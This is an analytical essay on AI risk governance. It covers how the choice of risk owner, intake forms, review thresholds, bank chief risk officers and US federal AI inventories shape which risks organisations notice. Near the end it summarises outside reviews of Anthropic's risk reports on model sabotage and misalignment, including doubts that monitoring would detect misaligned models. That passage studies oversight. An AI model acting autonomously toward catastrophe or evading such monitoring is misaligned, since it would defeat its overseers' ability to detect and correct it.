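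Managers may also notice less in larger organizations. Starbuck and Milliken cite an old finding in psychology that the smallest change people notice is roughly a fixed percentage of what they are used to. They suggest that an executive in a small firm might therefore be more sensitive to a single employee's needs than an executive in a large firm. By the same reasoning, 20 wrongly delayed payments would alarm managers in an office that handles 200 claims but go almost unnoticed in one that handles 100,000.

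These examples work better as illustrations than as proof, because everybody knows how the stories ended. Starbuck and Milliken themselves make this point about *Challenger*. Staff had bent the same rules and held the same kinds of discussion before earlier flights, and nobody called those actions mistakes when the shuttle came back safely.

In a controlled experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although most of those had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too, so medical training can't be the main reason. The search itself seems to have been enough to make people miss the gorilla, and training, if anything, made them slightly more likely to notice it.

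### Software developers and the privacy of data

Privacy is the closest parallel to AI risk, because it also involves technology, law and the treatment of people, and companies have been assigning it to executives for longer. It is also the clearest example of technologists treating a broad concern as only a security problem.

Regulators were asking companies to build privacy into products from the start, so Hadar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy by Designers*, interviewed 27 software developers who design systems in different industries to learn how they understood it. The developers tended to use the vocabulary of data security. They thought mainly about outsiders getting hold of the data, and much less about what their own organisation did with it.

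Suppose a shopping app records where its users go all day, encrypts the record and stores it safely. A developer who thinks of privacy as data security would call the app private. A user might object that the shop has no business knowing about a visit to a clinic, however well it protects the information. Encryption doesn't answer this objection because it only protects the record from attackers.

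This matches the suspicion about technology executives almost exactly, but the study can't show that professional background caused it. Hadar and colleagues interviewed only developers, so they had no lawyers or service managers for comparison. They also found that the organisation's "privacy climate", the signals it gave staff about how seriously to take privacy, strongly influenced what developers did. Developers with similar skills could therefore behave differently at different companies. Most of the developers interviewed also ranked far below a CIO, whose job includes dealing with people outside IT.

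### Privacy officers who widened the job, and others who shrank it

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, American scholars of law and technology, found a much broader outlook among corporate privacy officers. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers described privacy mainly in terms of customers' expectations and trust. They saw complying with the rules as part of the job, but didn't think it was enough.

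The law's vagueness had helped to produce this outlook. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US regulator of consumer privacy, could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and what counted as unfair kept changing. Because completing a fixed list of tasks couldn't protect a company, it needed someone who could guess what customers and regulators would object to next. That need gave privacy officers senior positions and a reason to be consulted early.

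In a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared companies in five countries. They found the most ambitious privacy management in the United States and Germany, whose privacy laws are very different. Privacy officers in France and Spain focused more on meeting detailed legal requirements, so people with similar titles did noticeably different work in different legal settings.

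The legal scholar Ari Waldman reached a gloomier view in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), after interviewing engineers, lawyers and other less senior staff who worked on technology products. Waldman found that chief privacy officers' broad vision of privacy rarely reached the teams designing the products. Engineers often took privacy to mean giving users a notice or keeping data secure, much as Hadar's developers did. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents, Waldman argued that privacy work inside these companies had become paperwork. Staff completed assessments and kept records that showed compliance, while the products collected data much as before.

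According to Waldman, this happened even to employees who sincerely cared about privacy. Companies gave privacy staff narrow tasks, kept them away from important design decisions and rewarded products that gathered more data. A privacy lawyer might believe that privacy means respect for customers, but spend the week checking whether a form was complete.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan asked admired leaders to describe their own work, which probably made that work sound better than it was, while Waldman, a critic of the industry, looked harder for failure. Both accounts could easily be true of the same company, if its chief privacy officer had a broad view and its product teams never heard about it. Neither account comes from a random sample, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

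Together, these findings count against the idea that a profession has one fixed view of risk, since privacy specialists widened the job in some settings and reduced it to compliance in others. Waldman's account also helps explain the "legal compliance" half of the original suspicion, which technical training does not explain well. Pressure to prove compliance produces paperwork whoever is in charge, as does the personal liability of senior managers in UK finance.

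A broad and uncertain duty seems to have encouraged privacy officers to think about people, while detailed duties can turn into checklists. But the uncertainty helped only because the regulator could enforce the duty and the privacy officers had some influence. A vague AI rule that nobody enforces would give executives no reason to look for risks.

### Training, incentives and selection

Suppose a CISO owns AI risk and the risk register fills up with security entries. Three explanations fit this pattern. Years of training may have made security problems easier for the CISO to see. The job may reward preventing breaches but not preventing unfair decisions. Or people who already worried about attackers may have chosen to work in security, and companies with the same worry may have chosen them to own AI risk.

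The explanations come apart when somebody changes jobs. Imagine that the company moves the CISO to run customer service, with bonuses that depend on complaints:

| Explanation | What the former CISO would notice in the new job | What the company could do about narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Still mostly security risks, perhaps for years | Appoint people with different training, or retrain the owner |
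| Current incentives | Complaints and wrong decisions, fairly soon | Change the owner's duties and measures of success |
| Selection | Still mostly security risks, because the worry came before the career | Change how it recruits and appoints owners |

Training and selection predict the same behaviour once people have entered a profession. To separate the two, researchers would have to study people before they entered and again some years later. Comparing security chiefs with lawyers at a single point in time can't do this, however large the sample.

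Most of the studies above can't separate all three. Dearborn and Simon's executives had nothing to gain from their answers, which is some evidence against immediate incentives, but they went back to their departments after the exercise and may have answered from habit. Walsh recorded whole careers, which helps to distinguish past experience from the current post, but people choose their careers. Hadar and colleagues found signs of both a shared technical vocabulary and the employer's influence, but couldn't say how much each contributed.

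Companies select chief executives partly by professional background. Benson and Worrell examined 832 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2009 and found that companies were more likely to hire someone with the same functional background as the person leaving. Research-oriented companies were also more likely to choose people from engineering or manufacturing. If these companies then pay close attention to technical problems, the chief executive's background may be as much a result of the company's priorities as a cause of them.

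The same could be true of AI. A company that mainly fears theft of its designs has good reason to put its CISO in charge of AI risk. A researcher who later compared its risk register with that of a lender whose head of compliance was in charge would find different risks, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the executives' professions.

Random assignment deals with this problem because it gives people a role unrelated to their past. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned people to act for the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a road accident. Both sides read the same documents and lost money if they failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

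Neither training nor selection can account for that gap. Knowing which side they were on was enough to change how people read the file, even though they had an incentive to predict the judge's award accurately. The participants were students who held their roles for less than a day, so the experiment doesn't show that training is unimportant over a long career. It does suggest that, as an easy precaution, an organisation could ask reviewers to list AI risks before telling them who will run the system and whose budget will benefit.

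The same lawyer worked on both the sceptical Robodebt advice and the later supportive advice. Because the person and the training stayed the same, selection and training can't explain the change, though this is only one case.

The evidence is therefore strongest for incentives and assigned roles, partly because researchers can change those in an experiment but can't easily give someone a different 20-year career. The third premise would need some rewording to reflect this: people seem to notice what their current job requires them to look for, and their profession matters partly because it helps determine which job they get. US federal chief AI officers have mixed degrees, but their other jobs are mostly in technology or data, and their current job is probably a better guide than their degrees to what they will notice.

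### Comparing professions on the same AI system

None of these studies showed the same AI system to a security chief, a lawyer and a service manager and compared what they found. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) made a more limited comparison in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners how important values such as fairness, privacy and safety were for AI systems in particular uses.

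On average, the practitioners rated these values as less important than the representative group did, and emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. People with more liberal views were more likely to put fairness first, but people who reported having experienced discrimination were not.

The survey supports the idea that people who build AI see it differently from the public, but it doesn't show that their profession is the cause, since AI practitioners also differ from the public in age, income, education and sex. The survey also gave respondents the list of values, so it measured how much they cared about fairness when prompted, and a practitioner who rates fairness highly might still never think to compare error rates.

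A better test would use a file like the one on the invented fraud flag, with its access logs, error rates and payment rules. CISOs, lawyers, risk officers and heads of benefits programmes would each review it alone. The researchers would ask half of each profession for the most important risk and the other half for every risk that should affect the decision. They would also tell some reviewers, chosen at random, that they were accountable for security breaches, and others that they were accountable for wrongly delayed payments.

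If profession explained the results, CISOs would miss the gap between groups A and B under every version of the instructions. If the question or the assigned duty explained them, CISOs and lawyers given the same instructions would answer similarly. To measure narrowing, the researchers would also need to ask each reviewer whether to approve the system and with what safeguards, because listing more risks wouldn't count if it didn't change either decision.

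The test wouldn't have to be very large. If 30% of CISOs and 60% of lawyers would spot the gap between the groups, testing about 42 of each with a single version of the instructions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the professions by the usual statistical standard. Smaller differences would need many more people. Dearborn and Simon's study included six sales executives and five from production.

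## How the owner's view reaches the rest of the organisation

A CISO who misses the unfair fraud flags does little harm if somebody else at the agency spots them and can get them fixed. The argument's fourth premise is that this rarely happens, because the rest of the organisation adopts the owner's view.

The claim that the choice of owner shapes which risks get noticed is most convincing where one executive controls which AI systems get a full review and what the reviewers ask. Research on banks suggests that appointing a risk executive may also make other managers less careful, though it is hard to tell from that research whether the appointment is the cause. Boards, reviewers, auditors and outsiders can all correct an owner's view, but much less effectively when they work from a form the owner wrote.

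### Six routes from the owner to everyone else

Most employees encounter the owner's view of AI risk through forms and routines, and never discuss it with the owner. Suppose the CISO of the invented benefits agency owns AI risk and the benefits office wants to buy the fraud flag.

The office first fills in an intake form, which the CISO's staff use to decide how closely to look at a new system. Eight of its ten yes-or-no questions cover data and access, such as whether the system holds personal information and whether a supplier can log in. The other two cover the people affected, including whether the system can delay a payment. The office truthfully answers yes to those three questions and no to the rest. None of the questions covers how often the system will be wrong, so the CISO's staff can't learn about the false flags from the form.

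The CISO requires a full review for any system with at least four yeses. The fraud flag has three, so it gets a short security check. A tool that summarises staff meetings gets the full review because it connects to the agency's email, calendars and files and is hosted by an outside supplier. Under a threshold like this, a system that could seriously affect the public can miss full review if that effect counts for no more than one extra connection. The agency could instead fully review every system that can delay a payment. Australia's policy works roughly this way, because any one of its conditions brings a use case into scope.

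Once the system is running, a fraud officer notices that most of the flags are wrong and wants to report it. The risk register offers four categories: data breach, outage, supplier failure and non-compliance. "Supplier failure" is the closest, so the entry goes to the contracts team, who check that the supplier has delivered what it promised. Other officers may not bother to report the problem. A risk's category determines who deals with it, and when a category is missing, a search of the records can look reassuring, as with the VA patient safety system that had no category for AI. An "other" category would help only if someone read those entries and created new categories from them.

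Hiring spreads the owner's view more slowly. A CISO will tend to recruit security analysts, who can test whether an outsider could break into the system but may never have compared error rates between groups. If a claimants' organisation asks whether the flag is fair, the analysts will probably forward the question to the supplier. They will also write the next version of the intake form. Even among risk departments, some concentrate on measurement, while others spend more time on scenarios and expert opinion. The first kind could easily miss a risk that nobody has measured yet.

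The board sees a quarterly page with the number of systems reviewed, the number of serious weaknesses still open and the share of staff trained. All three can improve while thousands of honest claimants wait for their money. Managers lower down soon learn which numbers the board asks about and spend their time on those. The board misses a harm that none of its numbers measure, unless a director asks for a figure such as the share of flags that officers later overturned.

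Finally, the owner's view reaches the rest of the organisation through the exceptions they grant. A CISO would probably refuse a request to launch without encryption, but might agree to skip a fairness comparison between groups that would delay the launch by six weeks. Owners find it easier to give up the safeguards that seem least important to them, and one of those might have caught a problem that nobody had thought to list. US agencies must report each waiver and publish a summary, which at least lets outsiders see whether the same safeguard is repeatedly waived.

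The order of these steps matters because only cases that meet the threshold get a full review. A lawyer, a statistician and a head of customer service who sit in on every full review will never see the fraud flag, which scored one point too low. If the agency can include their views at only one stage, it should do so when it designs the form and sets the threshold.

### What happened when banks appointed chief risk officers

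Banks offer the best evidence on whether naming a risk owner changes what other people do. Many appointed chief risk officers (CROs) around the same time, and researchers could follow what the banks did next.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an exchange rate or whether a borrower repays. Many of the banks moved risk experts into top management after new federal rules in the early 2000s, partly to show that they took risk seriously.

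According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives: over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. JP Morgan promoted a CRO in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives covered more than 20 times as much in underlying assets. The whole market was booming, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

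Pernell proposed two mechanisms. The first was the risk managers' professional agenda. They had gained influence during the turbulent 1980s and lost some of it in the prosperous 1990s, so they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. They promised to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. In Pernell's account, as reported by Newswise, CROs came to see safety margins as a waste of shareholders' money and derivatives as a way to bring risk right up to the permitted limit.

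Second, other managers may have relaxed. If a senior executive was now in charge of risk, the head of a trading desk had less reason to worry about it.

The first mechanism closely matches the fourth premise, because an expert's idea of risk spread through the bank. It also shows that a risk professional isn't always the cautious one. The second mechanism also matters for the premise, but it doesn't require the owner to persuade anybody. If the heads of claims and customer service stop looking for problems because AI risk now belongs to the CISO, the agency will catch only the problems the CISO notices.

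It is unclear how much of the change the CROs caused. The contrast between risky and traditional derivatives makes it less likely that these banks were simply growing faster. But the banks chose whether to appoint a CRO. One that planned to expand into complicated derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk expert first, and the plan would then explain both the appointment and the holdings. Figures on derivatives also don't show whether trading managers became less cautious, so the second mechanism is an interpretation. Pernell herself notes that many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble. She wonders whether Canadian CROs had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors there watched them more closely.

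*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is more encouraging about risk officers, at least those who report to the right people. It recorded how 372 US banks were organised in 2006 and compared their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38%. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns.

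Aebi and colleagues also knew whom the CRO reported to at 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones. After they allowed for size, capital, lending and other differences, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest. Where the CRO reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Their explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth may not pass on a CRO's warnings.

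These differences are large, but only seven banks had a CRO who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result. Because Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, the losses can't have caused them. But a cautious board might have insisted on hearing from the CRO and also kept the bank out of bad loans. To rule that out, the researchers needed an "instrument", something that changed the reporting line without affecting performance in any other way, and they acknowledged that no valid one existed. Share returns also measure how shareholders fared, not which risks a bank noticed.

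The two studies could both be right, though they seem to disagree. Pernell and colleagues looked at what banks with a CRO bought, and the later returns seem to have depended more on whom the CRO answered to. A CRO who shared a chief executive's appetite for growth would fit both results.

Banks that were forced to appoint a CRO allow a better test of cause. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required a CRO at publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied, and then compared banks just above and just below the size threshold. It measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and how far it fell on its worst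 days.

Neither comparison found that a CRO reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that a CRO increased it. Risk fell considerably after Congress passed the law, but the new CROs don't seem to have been the reason. Banks' annual filings did mention risk more often, using the word 170 times on average in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the CRO post as a nuisance, or filled it with people who couldn't catch serious problems. They also cite earlier research that scored the strength of a bank's whole risk function and found less risk at banks where that function was strong and independent. Their own study can't settle the question about reporting lines, because CROs are legally required to report to both the chief executive and a board committee.

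A cautious reading is that appointing an owner for AI risk changes little by itself and can do some harm if other people take it as permission to stop looking for risks. The owner's powers and reporting line probably matter more than the title. None of these studies measured whether a CRO changed the kinds of risk people recorded, so they support the fourth premise only indirectly.

### Mixed boards and independent reviewers

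The obvious way to limit the influence of one executive's view is to involve other people. US federal agencies do this through AI governance boards, and IP Australia through a panel of specialists. Such a board can help only with the systems that reach it. It is much more useful if any member can call in any system on the inventory. For example, a privacy officer who reads the entry "fraud flag, benefits office" might ask to see that system whatever its score.

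A board also has to meet often enough to do its work. Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns in the crisis, while each extra meeting a year was associated with better ones. In the main estimate, the two effects cancel out at between six and seven meetings a year, but the average committee met only about four times. Boards with more directors from banking and insurance did no better, and in some of the estimates they did worse. This is the same small and non-random sample, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable, but they suggest that appointing the right experts to a board may not help an agency much if the board meets only twice a year.

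A review is harder to avoid when it must happen before anyone can accept the risk. A reviewer who has seen similar systems may also ask why the file contains no error rates.

This depends on choosing a reviewer with different knowledge as well as a different boss. A second security analyst from another division would be independent of the project but would probably use the same checklist. A statistician from the benefits office would know what to calculate but might not want to embarrass a colleague. Rules tend to require independence but let the agency decide what expertise the reviewer needs, as OMB's do.

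### Three lines, and a category missing from all of them

Many banks and other large companies combine these checks in the three lines model, where the lines are the business, the risk function and internal audit. At the benefits agency, the benefits office would run the fraud flag, the risk function would decide what the office had to test, and the auditors would check whether it had done those tests.

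The model works well against a manager who wants to hide a known problem, since two other groups have reasons to look, but less well against a problem that nobody has named. The risk function writes a form with no question about groups A and B, the benefits office completes every box, and the auditors confirm that it did. All three have done their jobs properly, and all three have missed the gap. The banks' experience raises another worry, that a risk function won't restrain an activity it has its own reasons to favour.

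Auditors could do better by starting with the people affected. Suppose they pulled 50 flagged claims at random and read the fraud officers' conclusions. About 38 of the claims would be honest. The auditors could then look for a matching entry in the risk register and, when they found none, ask why. They might still miss the unfairness. About 14 of the 38 honest claimants would come from group A, which looks unremarkable unless the auditors know that group A makes up only 18% of all honest claimants.

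The first part of the model, ownership by the unit that uses the system, can dilute a single executive's influence. US and Australian policy both now favour this arrangement. An agency with 20 AI systems might have 20 risk owners, from units such as benefits, personnel and procurement, and they probably wouldn't all overlook the same things. A head of benefits who is responsible for the fraud flag also can't assume that the CISO is handling it, which should weaken the relaxing effect that Pernell suspected at banks.

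But those 20 owners probably all use the same form. Many of them will want the tool they are judging, and a small office may have nobody who can test it. Unit ownership therefore changes who decides more than it changes the information they get. It seems to work best when a central team tests the tool and the unit explains how a mistake would affect people.

### When an outsider reads the evidence

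AI developers have gone further than most organisations in letting outsiders check their judgments about risk. In an early trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Two other employees reviewed the report, as did the evaluation group METR, and Anthropic published both reviews.

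A year later, in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they disagreed with it about why the risk was low.

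They thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

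The disagreement matters in practice even though both sides rated the risk "low". If safeguards keep the risk down, a somewhat more capable model may be safe to use under the same safeguards. If the model's limited ability keeps it down, the rating no longer holds when the next model is more capable. A risk register that recorded only the final rating would not show this difference.

METR's reviewers had limited independence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

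For its second review, in November, METR had much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is the benefits agency's threshold problem at a much higher level, because the company that sets the threshold also judges whether its models have crossed it.

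Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

These cases count against the strong form of the fourth premise, since an outsider reached and published a different assessment of the owner's evidence. They don't show that outsiders identify kinds of risk the owner has missed. METR reviewed sections on subjects Anthropic had chosen, and METR's staff also specialise in severe risks from advanced AI. Their independence seems to have made them more sceptical in assessing the same list of risks. Someone who investigates medical errors or unfair hiring might have asked for a different list.

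An outsider's disagreement can also be hard to resolve. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore calls for the evidence itself to be made public. The benefits agency has an easier problem, because an outside statistician with access to the benefit claims could establish the 10% and 4% error rates in an afternoon, and the CISO could not reasonably dispute them.

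### One person answers, but others can look

A serious objection to involving so many participants is that if a board, a reviewer, a risk function and a business unit share ownership of AI risk, nobody may feel responsible for it. Each can assume that another has checked, and after an accident each can blame the others. VA's chat tools are an example of how this can happen without anyone intending it. A single owner knows they will be blamed, so they have a reason to find out what could go wrong.

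The bank studies weaken this objection a little, because they suggest people may also stop checking when there is one prominent owner. But the objection is still right about blame, because a person who could lose their job is likely to read the file more carefully than a committee that can't be fired.

The reply is that answering for a decision and controlling what gets examined are separate powers. One person can hold the first while several people hold the second. At the benefits agency, such an arrangement might look like this:

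| Step | Who controls it | What the risk owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the intake form | Security, privacy, legal and service staff jointly | Add questions, but not remove them |
| Full review | Any of those offices can require one | Require one too |
| Entries in the risk register | Any employee can add one; only internal audit can delete one | Answer it in writing |
| Decision to go ahead | The risk owner alone | Accept the risk, refuse or attach conditions |
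| Report to the board | The risk owner, with the reviewers' comments attached unedited | Explain any disagreement |

The other offices can add to what the owner has to consider but can't make the decision, so the owner can't blame them for it. An owner who can always ask for another test also has a poor excuse for not knowing about a risk. Under this arrangement, the Department of Human Services could not have quietly removed the references to income averaging from its own brief on Robodebt.

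Under this arrangement, people who can demand a review but aren't held responsible for the delay have little reason to limit their demands, and an owner with 200 register entries may read none of them properly. The agency could require anyone who objects to name a specific harm and the evidence that would settle the objection. It could also let the reviewers veto the most dangerous systems, but they should then share the blame for the decisions they help make.

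An owner can still read a clear warning and go ahead. Narrow attention didn't cause that failure, and the written record makes it much easier to establish what each person knew when they signed.

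## What AI risk records and surveys show

If an organisation adopts the AI risk owner's view of risk, its records should reflect that view. The fullest public records are the inventories of AI use that US federal agencies publish each year. They show missing safeguards and inconsistent labelling, but little evidence that the owner's profession explains either. In two large departments, the chief information officer was also the chief AI officer (CAIO), yet one department labelled 0.4% of its AI uses as high-impact and the other labelled 23%.

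Some parts of the records emphasize security approval, privacy paperwork and compliance. In those parts, central forms and rules mostly require these items, and every CAIO works from the same forms and rules.

### The federal inventory for 2025

For 2025, 41 federal agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which recalculates the figures from the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) file. The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not.

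Many agencies justified these exemptions by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the test can be hard for officials to apply because AI usually informs a person who then decides.

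The Department of Health and Human Services applied the test to a tool that handles notices about children separated from their parents at the border and extracts details about the parents from free text. The department had labelled the tool safety-impacting in 2024. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that in the 2025 inventory, the department decided the tool merely extracts data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be a fair reading of the definition, but a caseworker could still make a bad decision if the tool left out a parent's name.

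Agencies kept most of their risk labels when the rules changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they labeled 175 (85%) high-impact in 2025 and dropped the flag from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses gained the label for the first time.

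A missing label doesn't show which risks an official considered before leaving it off. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes agencies for applying the label inconsistently and typically describing each use in one sentence.

### What the form asks

The records are thin partly because of the form agencies fill in. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every question an agency may have to answer. The general questions cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and its supplier. They also cover whether the system has an authorisation to operate, whether it involves personal information, and where to find its privacy assessment.

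OMB requires answers about testing, potential impacts, independent review and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. For ordinary uses, agencies describe the benefits but have no field for harms. An inventory full of security authorisations and privacy links therefore doesn't show whether the CAIO considered wrong answers and unfair treatment.

The general question that comes closest to fairness is which demographic variables, if any, the AI uses as inputs. The hypothetical benefits agency could truthfully answer "none" for its fraud flag and still have the gap between groups A and B, because a model can produce that gap from job histories alone.

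The form also shows little about effects on staff. Agencies may report 20 common uses as a group by certifying that they have them. These include drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. The public learns least about these uses, which probably change office work more than any others.

For the high-impact uses, AI Analytics counted what agencies had reported about each safeguard:

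| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
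| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank does not mean the answer was "no", and many blanks are legitimate because the system was not yet deployed. But when Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% still lacked some required information.

Among systems for which agencies gave an answer other than "not applicable", 17% had an appeal process in place, compared with 35% that had completed testing. This gap would fit a focus on systems over the people they affect, but consultation, which also concerns people, ranked highest by a small margin. An appeal process is also harder to create than a test. An agency can test software in its own offices, while an appeal needs staff to hear it, a procedure and sometimes a change in the law.

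### The April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. Its updated inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply.

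Two agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI uses. The Energy Department removed it from its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since a general office assistant is not obviously the principal basis for any decision. But the agencies removed the labels when keeping them would have meant extra work, and the inventories don't show which reason mattered more.

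The Energy Department also had one of the very few waivers. Its CAIO waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required anyway.

There are too few waivers to reveal an owner's blind spots, though each one shows which safeguards the owner thinks an agency can do without. Relabelling a system removes all its safeguards at once and takes less paperwork than a waiver, so anyone studying what owners choose to give up should look at the relabelled systems first.

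Homeland Security posted its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the changes went in several directions:

- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased its earlier answers about safeguards.
- The department removed the label from a visa database with facial recognition, and explained that officers use it only as an advanced search.
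- The Transportation Security Administration added the label to a screening tool, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement retired a score, in use since 2019, that predicted whether people would abscond while their cases were pending.

Wirtschafter thought the inventory reflected differences in who filled it out, which seems about right. Neither an IT department fixated on security nor a careful review of rights would produce this pattern.

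Homeland Security then changed its rules with a directive that took effect in September. The department's CAIO can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, also noted that the chief privacy officer's duty was reworded from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them.

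This is the clearest documented case in these federal records of a risk role shrinking toward legal compliance. The role shrank because the department rewrote the job, not because of the officer's profession. A privacy officer of any professional background now has weaker grounds for objecting to a lawful but intrusive tool. The directive is recent, so it is too early to tell whether the officer's reviews have changed.

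### Labels beside the CAIO's main job

The table lists each agency's high-impact share and the other posts its CAIO held in 2025 or 2026. The counts come from AI Analytics, and the VA official's titles come from a U.S. Congress (2025) hearing record.

| Department | CAIO's other post | High-impact uses | All uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Chief technology officer | 215 | 367 | 59% |
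| Homeland Security | CIO | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | Nominee to lead the advanced research agency | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| State | Acting chief data officer | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Treasury | Counsellor to the secretary | 4 | 129 | 3% |
| Agriculture | Chief data officer | 4 | 162 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | CIO | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |

Technology executives are at both the top and the bottom, and the two CAIOs without a technology or data post, at Energy and the Treasury, are in the middle. Under the simple version of the argument, we would expect technology executives to cluster at the bottom.

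The differences in labelling also aren't evidence that technologists are good at spotting high-impact AI, because the number of high-impact uses depends on what a department does. VA runs hospitals, and Homeland Security screens travellers and detains people. OMB presumes that medical devices and biometric identification are high-impact, so these departments start with more uses that qualify. The Treasury's CAIO would have labelled far more uses as high-impact at VA, even with the same knowledge of risk. NASA labelled one use out of 425, and told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research.

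Mission doesn't explain everything either. Brookings counted 89 uses at Health and Human Services that support health and medical services, but the department's only two high-impact uses both check people's identity. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, Homeland Security first classed 33% of its uses as affecting safety or rights in 2024, then cut the figure to 20%. The department's work can hardly have changed that much in between, so officials' discretion must account for much of the drop.

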